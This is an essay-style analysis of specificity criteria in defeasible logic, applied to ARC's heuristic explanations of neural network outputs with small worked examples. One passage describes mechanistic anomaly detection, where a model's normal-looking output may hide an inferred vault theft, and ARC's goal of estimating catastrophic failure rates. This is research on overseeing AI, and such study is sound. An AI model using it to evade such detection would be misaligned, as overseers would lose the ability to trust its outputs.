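For the students, K contains only "students are young adults", so the priority applies only when that default can be used. For Edna, K is empty because the link from emus to birds is strict, so the priority always applies. Dung and Son prove that their approach captures inheritance reasoning in networks without cycles or inconsistencies, but it can fail to give any answer for some other sets of rules. They also give an efficient translation into Reiter's default logic.

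The first condition is relevant to a complaint that Dung and Son attribute to Yves Moinard, that Poole's definition creates unnecessary priorities, even among defaults that are consistent with each other. For example, suppose emus run and birds have feathers. "Edna is a bird" activates only the argument that she has feathers, while "Edna is an emu" activates both arguments. Poole's definition therefore makes the argument that she runs strictly more specific, although an emu can run and have feathers. This does no harm in DeLP, but a system that stored the priority and later compared longer arguments by their weakest links could use it to decide an unrelated dispute. Under Dung and Son's definition, the priority never arises.

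### Specificity in law

Lawyers use specificity as an official principle, so its legal use does not depend on statistics or on what most people find intuitive. Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, writes that continental legal systems generally accept it for regulations. In one of his examples, a contract binds only the parties under one rule, but under another, a contract to rent a house also binds any new owner of the house. The second rule prevails because it is more specific, since every contract to rent a house is a contract. Such a case is easy for a lawyer, and Prakken suggests that specificity marks part of the boundary between easy and hard cases.

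A harder example is a wall with loose bricks near a road. Loose bricks are a maintenance deficiency, which the landlord must deal with, but loose bricks near a road are a dangerous situation, which the tenant must deal with. Under a definition Loui proposed in 1987, the argument for the tenant's duty is preferable because it uses more facts. Under Poole's criterion the two arguments are incomparable, since "there is a maintenance deficiency" activates only the argument for the landlord's duty and "there is a dangerous situation" activates only the argument for the tenant's.

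Prakken agrees with Poole. The rule about dangerous situations covers dangers of every kind, many of which have nothing to do with maintenance, so nothing suggests that the lawmaker meant it as an exception to the landlord's duty. The same objection applies to CP1, which can use only the facts about the bricks and the road as tests. "The wall has loose bricks" activates only the argument about the landlord, and adding "it is near a road" activates both, so under CP1 the tenant is responsible.

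In law, specificity can conflict with other criteria. A later law generally prevails over an earlier one, and a higher law, such as a constitution, over a lower one, such as a statute. If parliament re-enacted the general rule about contracts after the special rule about rented houses, the general rule would prevail by date and the special rule by specificity. A traditional maxim favours the earlier special law, but it is only a presumption about what the legislature intended. Rank normally takes precedence over both date and specificity, so a detailed statute cannot override a general constitutional right. A program cannot determine a rule's date or rank from its logical form, so it needs a separate ordering to use them.

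### Choosing among a machine's answers

*The RatioLog Project* reports the results of ranking the LogAnswer system's candidate answers with Wirth and Stolzenburg's corrected ordering. The system draws on 29.1 million sentences from the German Wikipedia and 12,000 background facts and rules. For each question, it selects up to 200 passages, and a theorem prover tries to derive an answer from each.

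The researchers ran the ordering on all of CLEF-2008, a collection of test questions from an international evaluation campaign. Computing time was not a problem, but almost all the candidate answers were incomparable.

One reason they give is that applying the ordering requires knowing which rules are strict and which are defaults, and they found no obvious way to tell for the rules in the test data. The other is that the system's knowledge was mostly linguistic, such as who performs the action in a sentence, with little about which classes contain which. The ordering did work on small examples that included such knowledge, including one about an emu named Tom.

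Another technique in the same project did improve the answers. Comparing each candidate with earlier ones that people had marked as good or bad raised the share of questions whose top-ranked answer was correct from 58 to 61 percent.

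## Can a heuristic explanation of a network output be written as a defeasible argument?

The LogAnswer researchers could not tell which of their rules were strict and which were defaults. In a neural network, every rule is strict, because the output follows from the input and the weights by exact arithmetic. Defaults become useful when someone wants to know what the network does on average, over more inputs than anyone could try. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend, calls an account of this kind a heuristic explanation. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, such an explanation is based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, which makes its conclusion "defeasible".

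### The presumption of independence

The standard examples come from number theory. Nobody has proved how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but mathematicians can estimate it. About one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If x being prime has no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime for about one number in 200. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states the assumption behind this estimate as a general rule. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying. Similarly, we estimate the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

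Further information can overturn the presumption. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. For x and x + 1, the presumption also gives a one in 200 chance that both are prime, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3.

Before anyone noticed this, the presumption would have implied with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities cover only chance, not the risk of having overlooked something. As with Poole's defaults, one can use the presumption without claiming that it holds in any particular share of cases.

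Terence Tao had described the same heuristic in 2012. He also described one for events with a known connection, which is to account for the connection and then treat the events as otherwise independent.

### Estimators that take arguments as input

A proof checker determines whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. It has to accept a set because no single argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both.

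*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits, which are the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. If we know nothing about a digit, our best guess is 4.5, so the first estimate of the sum is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

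An estimator should also respect proofs, and its answer should not depend on irrelevant arguments or on the order of the arguments. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements. Their best attempt, which takes advice about which correlations to track, often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A good estimator's estimate can become less accurate with more information. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. If someone proves that A is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the first estimate was closer.

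### Estimating what a network does

Since 2025, ARC has worked towards the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. Sampling, the usual method, runs the network on random inputs and takes the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an estimator can meet this goal if it has the weights and a short explanation of their structure. The estimator must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests an average of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Its estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. The estimator can answer 1 only if the explanation contains a reason why the other inputs behave the same way.

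In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Multilayer perceptrons are a simple kind of layered network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order.

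For a network with n units per layer, the method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof applies to sufficiently small errors in networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

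Random weights are the easy case because they contain no learned structure to explain. ARC does not expect the same method to work even for two-layer networks with a trained second layer, since the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest.

### Finding out what a model knows

One reason to want such explanations is that a model's output may not reveal what the model has inferred internally. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In every training case, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. But a thief could replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and a good model would then predict the same images.

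ARC proposes explaining why the model normally predicts images of a diamond, then checking whether the same explanation covers each new case. If it doesn't, the model may have predicted a theft even though its output looks normal. The explanations of the two cases differ in their intermediate claims, because the diamond stays in place in one and someone replaces it in the other.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes this part of the programme as mostly set aside for now and notes that nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. Current work focuses on explaining why models perform well and estimating how often they would fail catastrophically. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation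 is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### A translation into facts, rules and defaults

The following translation is a proposal and does not come from ARC's papers or the literature on specificity. The example network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden unit a is 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the hidden unit b is 1 if x₂ or x₃ is 1. The output is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

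| Heuristic explanation | Defeasible argument | In the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Measured or computed property | Fact | a is 1 for three quarters of the inputs, and so is b |
| Architecture | Strict rule | The average output equals the share of inputs for which a and b are both 1 |
| Presumption of independence | Default | If a and b are each 1 for three quarters of the inputs, both are 1 for 9/16 of them |
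| Derived statistic | Intermediate claim | a and b are both 1 for 9/16 of the inputs |
| Estimate | Conclusion | The estimated average output is 9/16, or 0.5625 |

A second explanation uses the fact that a and b share the input x₂. When x₂ is 1, both are 1. When x₂ is 0, a equals x₁ and b equals x₃, so each is 1 with probability 1/2. If we presume they are independent in this case, both are 1 with probability 1/4. The estimate is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or 0.625. This is exact, since the output is 1 for five of the eight possible inputs.

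Researchers who study the inner workings of image classifiers already use similar defaults. In one network, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. To explain the later neuron by the earlier one, they assume no other neuron cancels the signal, unless someone finds one that does. In Wu and colleagues' method, the intermediate claims are the cumulants of each layer, and the default is roughly that the untracked cumulants are zero.

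If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the translation can state as a fact only that they are correlated on those 100. A default that extended the correlation to all inputs would break ARC's rule against generalizing from samples of a model's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View* does allow using samples to learn about the inputs themselves, such as how often people ask for help with homework.

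ARC does not require an estimator to check an explanation's claims. In a defeasible argument, facts are true by definition, so an unchecked claim would have to be a presumption. An explanation could also just state the average output. ARC prevents this by requiring one explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Objections also work differently in the two frameworks. Learning that a and b share an input removes the reason for the estimate of 9/16 but does not by itself supply another estimate. In Pollock's terms, this is an undercutting defeater. Attacks in DeLP are rebutting, so an objection has to come with an alternative conclusion, as the second explanation does.

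### When do two estimates conflict?

The estimates 0.5625 and 0.625 differ, but they do not obviously contradict each other. In DeLP, one could add a strict rule that a quantity has only one value, but then 0.5625 would conflict with 0.5626 as much as with 0.9. An estimate is also not normally meant as the exact value. For example, 4.5 is a sensible estimate for an unknown digit, although no digit is 4.5. If an argument concluded "the digit is 4.5", DeLP would reject it because it contradicts the strict knowledge that digits are whole numbers.

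A threshold avoids both problems. A final default then leads from the estimate to either "the average is above 0.6" or "the average is not above 0.6" as the argument's conclusion. The two explanations of the small network conflict at this threshold but agree at a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold should therefore depend on the question that someone wants to answer. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a model's output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ if the conditions are independent and 10⁻⁶ if they always occur together. Explanations that support these two estimates conflict if the acceptable risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a hundred thousand.

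A threshold discards information about the size of an estimate, since 0.59 and 0.01 both count as "not above 0.6". Intervals would keep more of that information. For example, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues estimate that a certain range contains about 1,000 primes, and are confident that the number is between 500 and 2,000. Two such estimates would conflict if their intervals did not overlap, but each explanation would then have to justify its interval as well as its estimate.

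### How much is strictly known?

If all the weights and arithmetic count as strict knowledge, the comparison becomes trivial. The strict rules then imply that the small network's average output is 0.625. The explanation that gives 0.5625 contradicts these rules, so it is not an argument in DeLP.

The better explanation is also excluded. García and Simari show that if a statement follows from the facts and strict rules, the only argument for it is the one with no defaults.

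| Strictly known about the small network | Argument that the average is not above 0.6 | Argument that it is above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a and b are each 1 | Available | Not available |
| Also how a and b depend on x₂ | Available | Available, using defaults |
| Also the output for all eight inputs | Ruled out | Available only without defaults |

CP1 allows arguments that contradict the strict rules, but its first clause has a similar effect to excluding them. An exact derivation beats every explanation whose conclusion does not follow from strict knowledge. This is correct but unhelpful, because heuristic explanations are needed only when the exact answer is unavailable. With 100 binary inputs instead of three, for example, there would be about 10³⁰ cases to check.

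Strict knowledge must therefore include only what someone has computed. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues similarly describe estimates as those of an observer who "has instead only done the computations described" in the arguments. The facts and strict rules would then include only the calculations that the explanations spell out, much as Wirth and Stolzenburg's practical method keeps only the rule instances that a theorem prover has used. To compare two explanations, one would pool their calculations and judge both against the same strict knowledge.

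This changes the meaning of Poole's distinction between necessary and contingent facts, because an arithmetic step is necessary whether or not anyone has carried it out. With the limit in place, doing more calculations can also invalidate an argument that was acceptable before. This is normal in DeLP, where adding a fact or strict rule can do the same.

### Merging or choosing

Even with a threshold and limited strict knowledge, the frameworks treat two arguments differently. A specificity criterion prefers one or leaves the conflict unresolved, whereas an estimator should use the information in both. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), treats arguments as observers with different knowledge, which the estimator has to combine.

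Christiano, Neyman and Xu illustrate the difference with round trips that visit every point of a network once. The weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its links, and the task is to estimate the total weight of all such trips. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that the estimate based on the average link weight is 100. Taking into account only the links that leave each point lowers the estimate from 100 to 50. Taking into account only the links that arrive at each point raises it from 100 to 160. If we presume that the two corrections are independent, we can apply both by multiplying 100 by 0.5 and by 1.6, which gives a merged estimate of 80.

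If the question is whether the total exceeds 100, one argument supports yes and the other supports no. Each uses information that the other lacks, so they are incomparable and DeLP leaves the question undecided. The merged estimate gives an answer that neither argument could justify alone.

One can imitate merging by adding a default for each combination of findings. In the example of the 20 digits, one default leads from "the first digit is 5" to an estimate of 90.5, another from "the second digit is 4" to 89.5, and a third from both findings to 90. The third is the most specific because it requires both findings. But there are more than a million ways to choose which of the 20 digits are known, and each needs its own default. The estimator uses a single rule for all of them, adding up the known digits and counting 4.5 for each of the others.

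Merging two arguments is more like choosing between them when one corrects a presumption that the other relies on. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if ten apparently unrelated intermediate values are all 1, and each is 1 half the time. The estimate is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If someone then proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should rise all the way to about 2⁻⁹, or one in 500, and not to a figure in between, because the first estimate treated those two values as independent. The new argument overrides the first much as "emus do not fly" overrides "birds fly".

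### Networks as graphs of arguments

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) connects neural networks with formal argumentation in a different way. It shows that a class of layered networks can be read as graphs of arguments with numerical strengths. Each neuron is an argument, and a connection between neurons is support if its weight is positive and an attack if its weight is negative. The network's own arithmetic determines each argument's strength.

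For example, suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and connects to a third neuron with weight 2, while another has an activation of 0.8 and connects to the third with weight −1. The support is 1 and the attack is 0.8, so together they contribute 0.2 to the third neuron's input. This method adds the two sides, so neither defeats the other as it could under specificity.

Potyka acknowledges that the translation does not make networks much easier to understand, because they are so large and dense. Later methods try to produce readable explanations. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) objects to "flat" explanations, which relate inputs to outputs without showing the steps between, and builds arguments from the intermediate nodes. According to *ILLC* (2025), SpArX compresses a multilayer perceptron and then turns the smaller network into an argument graph. *ILLC* compresses the network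 layer by layer to make the explanation more faithful to the network's structure. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) deals with a simpler model, a logistic regression that classifies texts by the patterns they contain, and proves that the argument graph always gives the same answer as the model.

These graphs represent how a network calculates an output, while a heuristic explanation estimates the result of calculations that nobody has carried out. The graphs need no presumptions of independence, because the weights and activations are already known. In the small network, a and b would be two arguments that support the output. The graph would not show the two explanations of the average output, because they differ only in their presumptions about how often a and b are both 1.

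## Which criteria can rank two explanations with different intermediate claims?

Suppose a network has three units, each of which fires (outputs 1) for half of all inputs, and we want to know how often all three fire at once. Different findings about the units lead to different estimates. When these fall on opposite sides of a threshold, they give conflicting conclusions that a specificity criterion can compare. The criteria and the abstract program called Example 20 come from the literature, but the network cases and the verdicts on them are new analysis.

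### One explanation extends the other

If we know only how often each unit fires, presuming independence gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Now suppose someone finds that, on any input, units 1 and 2 either both fire or both stay silent. They then fire together half the time. If we presume that unit 3 is independent of them, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

With a threshold of 0.2, the two explanations become two defaults:

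- Independence explanation: the rates → not above 0.2
- Agreement explanation: the rates and the agreement → above 0.2

Both conclusions need a default, because the findings alone allow any share from 0 to 0.5.

Under P2, any set that non-trivially activates the agreement explanation contains both the rates and the agreement, so it activates the independence explanation too. The rates alone activate only the independence explanation. The agreement explanation is therefore strictly more specific. CP1 ranks them the same way because these test sets contain only facts.

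Conditional entailment compares the defaults instead. If we know only the rates and the agreement, the default about the rates alone contradicts the default about both, so the first must rank below the second. Knowing only the rates does not force the opposite ranking, because three units can each fire half the time without units 1 and 2 agreeing. We therefore give up the default about the rates alone and conclude that the share is above 0.2.

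Wirth and Stolzenburg illustrate this pattern with a visit to one's grandparents. Somebody comes into the house, which suggests the lovely grandmother, but the person is noisy, which suggests the grouchy grandfather. The argument for the grandfather uses everything the other argument uses plus the noise, so it is more specific under both P3 and CP1.

In cases like these, we can quickly get CP1's verdict by comparing the facts each explanation uses, without considering its intermediate claims. Wirth and Stolzenburg prove that if the only general strict knowledge consists of plain statements, an argument without unnecessary defaults has exactly one minimal activation set. This set consists of the case's facts that appear as conditions in the argument's defaults. We can therefore list these facts for each explanation. If one list contains the other and more, the explanation with the longer list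 wins. If the lists are the same, the explanations tie. Otherwise, they are incomparable.

### Example 20: two routes from overlapping facts

The explanations in the first case had no intermediate claims. Wirth and Stolzenburg's Example 20, which appeared earlier as the story of Ana the nurse, has one on each side. The facts are a and b, there are no strict rules, and the defaults are:

- a and b give c₁, and c₁ gives "high".
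- a gives c₂, and c₂ gives "not high".

The example can describe the three units if we read the symbols as follows.

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| a | Each unit fires for half of the inputs |
| b | Units 1 and 2 receive almost the same signals |
| c₁ | Units 1 and 2 fire together for at least 48 percent of the inputs, and unit 3 fires for half |
| c₂ | Units 2 and 3 fire together for 25 percent of the inputs, and unit 1 fires for half |
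| high | All three fire together for more than 20 percent of the inputs |

The step to c₁ is a default because a small difference in the signals might still make units 1 and 2 differ. The step from c₁ to "high" relies on the assumption that unit 3 is independent of units 1 and 2, which gives an estimate of at least 24 percent. The c₂ argument relies on two assumptions, first that units 2 and 3 are independent and then that unit 1 is independent of both, which together give an estimate of 12.5 percent.

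P2 finds the two arguments incomparable, because {c₁} activates only the argument for "high" and {c₂} activates only the argument for "not high".

CP1 prefers the argument for "high", which needs both a and b, just as it preferred the argument that Ana drinks coffee.

For conditional entailment, we have to look for conflicts with each default in turn, as with the defaults about Fred.

- Suppose a, b and c₁. The other three defaults give both "high" and "not high", so together they conflict with "a and b give c₁". At least one of them must rank below it.
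- Suppose c₁ and "high". If a is false, nothing forces c₂, so no set conflicts with "c₁ gives high".
- Suppose a and c₂. If b is false, nothing forces c₁, so no set conflicts with "a gives c₂".
- Suppose c₂ and "not high". If a and c₁ are false, every default holds, so no set conflicts with "c₂ gives not high".

So there is only one requirement. When a and b are both facts, every world violates at least one default, and a world that violates two or more is worse than a world that violates only one of those defaults. That leaves four possibilities.

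| The one default violated | c₁ | c₂ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b give c₁ | False | True | Not high |
| c₁ gives "high" | True | True | Not high |
| a gives c₂ | True | False | High |
| c₂ gives "not high" | True | True | High |

The world in the top row is never preferred, because some other default always ranks below "a and b give c₁", so c₁ is true. But one admissible order ranks "c₁ gives high" below "a and b give c₁" and leaves all other pairs unranked. Under that order, the other three worlds are all preferred, and "high" is true in some of them and false in others. Conditional entailment therefore accepts the intermediate claim c₁ but draws no conclusion about "high".

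*A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* reports earlier work showing that conditional entailment is weak in some respects and "violates some form of defeasible specificity". The paper suggests that its own MP-closure, which uses a single ranking of the defaults, may support more conclusions. A single ranking does not settle Example 20, because it places "a and b give c₁" above the other three defaults but ranks those three equally, so the same three worlds remain.

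In this network, CP1's answer is also correct if both intermediate claims are true. Unit 2 fires for 50 percent of the inputs, and units 1 and 2 fire together for at least 48 percent, so unit 2 fires without unit 1 for at most 2 percent. Units 2 and 3 fire together for 25 percent, so all three fire together for at least 23 percent. The two claims are compatible, and the mistake is in the last step of the c₂ argument, which relies on the assumption that unit 1 is independent of the others.

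### Cutting and rewording the claims

P2 and conditional entailment can rank the two explanations once we remove the intermediate claims. The defaults are then "a and b give high" and "a gives not high", the same pattern as in the agreement and independence explanations. All three criteria rank "high" above "not high". Other small changes to Example 20 also affect the results.

| Change to Example 20 | P2 | CP1 | Conditional entailment |
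|---|---|---|---|
| None | Incomparable | High | No conclusion |
| Cut c₁ and c₂ | High | High | High |
| Cut only c₁ | High | High | High |
| Cut only c₂ | Incomparable | High | No conclusion |
| Replace "c₁ gives high" with "a and c₁ give high" | High | High | High |
| Make "a and b give c₁" a strict rule | Incomparable | Incomparable | No conclusion |

Of the claims c₁ and c₂, only c₁ causes the problem. The argument for "high" has the advantage of using b as well as a, but its last default mentions neither. Someone who is told only c₁ can conclude "high" without knowing anything that would support the opposing argument, so b no longer affects the comparison under P2. Conditional entailment has a similar problem because it tests "c₁ gives high" in a context where a may be false, which gives no reason to rank the opposing defaults lower.

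Repeating a in the last default solves this. Any test set that activates the argument for "high" then contains a, which also activates the argument for "not high". Under conditional entailment, supposing a, c₁ and "high" now conflicts with the two defaults about c₂, so at least one of those defaults must rank below "a and c₁ give high". Every preferred world then violates one of the defaults about c₂, and "high" is true in all these worlds.

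Whether the last default mentions a can depend only on wording. As worded in the table of readings, c₁ includes the rate of unit 3, so it supplies all the numbers for the last step. If c₁ were only the claim that units 1 and 2 fire together for at least 48 percent of the inputs, the writer would have to add "given that unit 3 fires half the time" to the last default. That information comes from a, and P2 and conditional entailment would then prefer "high", even though the reasoning and the numbers would be the same in both versions.

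CP1 doesn't depend on this choice, but the last row of the table shows a weakness of its own. Suppose someone examines the weights and proves that units 1 and 2 fire together for at least 48 percent of the inputs. The step from a and b to c₁ is now a strict rule, so c₁ is certain, and CP1 accepts it as a test fact. It activates only the argument for "high", while a activates only the argument for "not high", and CP1's preference disappears. The argument for "high" has become more reliable, yet it has lost its higher rank. (Repeating a in the last default prevents this too.)

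Similarly, the agreement explanation wins under P2 and conditional entailment only if we don't count its estimate as a separate step. Suppose we write "the rates and the agreement give an estimate of 0.25", followed by "an estimate of 0.25 gives above 0.2", and treat the independence explanation the same way. The result is Example 20, with the two estimates as c₁ and c₂. The explanations are then incomparable under P2, and conditional entailment yields no conclusion.

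If the last step of each explanation is strict, the agreement explanation again ranks higher under all three criteria. A strict last step is reasonable if "above 0.2" describes the estimate rather than the true share. In the grandparents example, a default leads from the noise to the grandfather, and a strict rule leads from the grandfather to "not lovely". "It is the grandfather" therefore yields the conclusion without any default, so the non-triviality condition excludes it as a test fact.

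The ranking also depends on how the facts are stated. Someone might record the rates and the agreement as a single fact: "units 1 and 2 carry one signal, which is on half the time, and unit 3 fires half the time." In the rule language, this is a new statement with no connection to the old ones. No criterion can then rank the agreement explanation above the independence explanation, because each starts from a fact that the other does not use. Adding a strict rule that the combined fact implies the rates restores the preference.

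An irrelevant fact can also change a verdict. Suppose the writer of the independence explanation adds the condition "unit 3 has a negative bias" (a constant that lowers its input), although the estimate does not use the bias. The independence explanation then requires the rates and the bias, while the agreement explanation requires the rates and the agreement, so none of the criteria can rank them. DeLP bars unnecessary defaults from an argument but does not check whether each condition within a default is necessary. If the writer added both the bias and the agreement and still concluded "not above 0.2", the resulting argument would beat the agreement explanation under all three criteria.

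The comparison is meaningful only if the people who write the explanations share a vocabulary and a rule for deciding which findings may appear as conditions, and the criteria provide neither.

### Crossed claims

In the cases so far, one explanation uses all the facts that the other does. More often, two people who study the same network will make findings that only partly overlap. Suppose both know the rates, but one finds that units 1 and 2 always agree, and the other finds that units 2 and 3 fire together for 10 percent of the inputs.

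The agreement explanation again gives 0.25. The pair explanation rests on the assumption that unit 1 is independent of units 2 and 3, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The threshold needs some care here. Three units cannot all fire more often than two of them do, so the pair finding proves that the share is at most 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the pair explanation would need no default at all, and it would win as soon as someone wrote down this calculation. A threshold of 0.08 gives a real conflict between defaults, since each person's findings alone leave both answers possible:

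- Agreement explanation: the rates and the agreement → above 0.08
- Pair explanation: the rates and the pair finding → not above 0.08

The rates activate only the agreement explanation when combined with the agreement, and only the pair explanation when combined with the pair finding. The rates, the agreement and the pair finding are all facts, so the explanations are incomparable under both P2 and CP1. Under conditional entailment, each default can hold in a network where the other's condition is false, so the defaults do not conflict and neither has priority. Some preferred worlds keep one default and some keep the other.

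| Case | P2 | CP1 | Conditional entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (0.125) against agreement (0.25) | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| Example 20, with c₁ and c₂ | Incomparable | High | No conclusion |
| Example 20, without c₁ and c₂ | High | High | High |
| Agreement (0.25) against pair (0.05) | Incomparable | Incomparable | No conclusion |

Merging the findings gives the exact answer. If unit 1 always does the same as unit 2, then all three units fire exactly when units 2 and 3 do. The share of inputs for which this happens is 0.10, which is above 0.08.

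We could also treat each finding as a correction to the independence estimate of 0.125, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu do with round trips through a network of points. The agreement alone doubles the estimate to 0.25, and the pair finding alone multiplies it by 0.4, to 0.05. Applying both corrections gives 0.125 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.10, the same as the exact calculation.

A merged estimate can fall outside the range of the estimates it combines. If units 2 and 3 fire together for 40 percent of the inputs instead of 10, the pair explanation gives 0.20 and the agreement explanation still gives 0.25. The exact share is 0.40, so either estimate, or their average, would be far too low.

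DeLP can give a wrong answer in this variant, although the two explanations are incomparable. Suppose the threshold is 0.22 and the independence explanation is also available. Its estimate of 0.125 supports "not above 0.22".

1. The agreement explanation is strictly more specific than the independence explanation and defeats it.
2. The pair explanation also supports "not above 0.22". It is incomparable with the agreement explanation and therefore blocks it.
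3. The agreement explanation cannot appear again on the same path, so nothing defeats the pair explanation.

The independence explanation is reinstated, and DeLP concludes that the share is not above 0.22, when it is actually 0.40. This conclusion rests on the presumption that all units are independent, even though each of the other two findings shows that some are not. Alessio's filter would remove the independence explanation before the dispute and leave the question undecided. Conditional entailment also draws no conclusion.

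Preferring the more specific explanation does not guarantee a better estimate in a particular network, even when the criteria agree. In the earlier network, units 2 and 3 fire together for 10 percent of the inputs. If nobody has discovered this yet, all three criteria prefer the agreement explanation to the independence explanation.

| Explanation | Estimate | Distance from the true share, 0.10 |
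|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Agreement | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agreement and pair, merged | 0.10 | 0 |

The preferred estimate is six times as far from the truth as the rejected one, and it is on the wrong side of the original threshold of 0.2. This does not show that the preference was mistaken, because the preferred estimate could still be more accurate on average. Suppose that, in networks with these rates and this agreement, all three units fire together for 25 percent of the inputs on average. An estimate of 0.25 then has a smaller mean squared error than one of 0.125, by 0.125² or about 0.016, even though it is less accurate in some of the networks. The rules contain no information about whether the average is 25 percent, which depends on how trained networks turn out.

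Merging can also settle Example 20. The calculation that gave a share of at least 23 percent uses a, c₁ and c₂, so we can add a strict rule that these three together give "high". This creates a merged argument that derives c₁ from a and b, derives c₂ from a, and then applies the strict rule. Any set that activates the merged argument non-trivially contains a and either b or c₁, and also activates the argument for "not high". Since a alone activates only the argument for "not high", the merged argument is strictly more specific, even under P2. With the new rule, conditional entailment also concludes "high". The criteria can give the correct result here, but only after someone has worked out what the two claims imply together.

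### What numerical intervals would add

Lukasiewicz's version of conditional entailment, which uses probability intervals, could return an estimate directly instead of a yes-or-no answer about a threshold. To use it, we can treat each unit's firing as a statement whose probability is the share of inputs on which the unit fires.

Lukasiewicz proves that if all the facts, strict rules and defaults are jointly consistent, his method gives exactly the conclusions that follow from them by ordinary probability. No default has to give way, so the method merges the information instead of choosing between two arguments. For the three units, the findings alone give these results:

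| Findings | Share of inputs for which all three units fire |
|---|---|
| Rates | 0 to 0.5 |
| Rates and agreement | 0 to 0.5 |
| Rates and pair | 0 to 0.1 |
| Rates, agreement and pair | Exactly 0.10 |

The last row is the merged answer. Comparing the agreement and pair explanations could not produce it under any of the three criteria. The other rows are much less informative than the heuristic estimates because the method does not assume independence. Learning that units 1 and 2 always agree doesn't narrow the interval at all.

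We can try to add the presumption as defaults:

- If unit 1 fires, unit 2 fires with a probability of 0.5.
- If units 1 and 2 both fire, unit 3 fires with a probability of 0.5.

With the rates, these defaults give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If we then learn that units 1 and 2 always agree, this overrides the default about unit 2 but not the one about unit 3, and the result is 0.25. Adding the pair finding overrides both defaults and gives 0.10. The method therefore reproduces three of the four estimates without a threshold or a separate default for each combination of findings.

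It does not reproduce the fourth. Given the rates and the pair finding but not the agreement, the two defaults conflict because together they imply a share of 0.125, and the pair finding limits the share to at most 0.10. We drop the default about unit 2 because it ranks lower, which leaves an interval from 0 to 0.10. To get 0.05, we would need a different default, that unit 1 fires with a probability of 0.5 if units 2 and 3 both fire.

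Adding that default makes the problem worse, because it leaves no admissible order. Lukasiewicz's method checks for conflicts with a default by treating the default's condition as certain. If units 1 and 2 are certain to fire, then unit 1 always fires when units 2 and 3 do, which violates the new default. If units 2 and 3 are certain to fire, then unit 3 always fires when units 1 and 2 do, which violates the old one. Each default must therefore rank below the other.

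The same happens with just two units if we add both "if unit 1 fires, unit 2 fires with probability 0.5" and the reverse. Independence holds in both directions, but the method can accept such a default in only one, so the writer has to choose the direction before knowing which findings will turn up.

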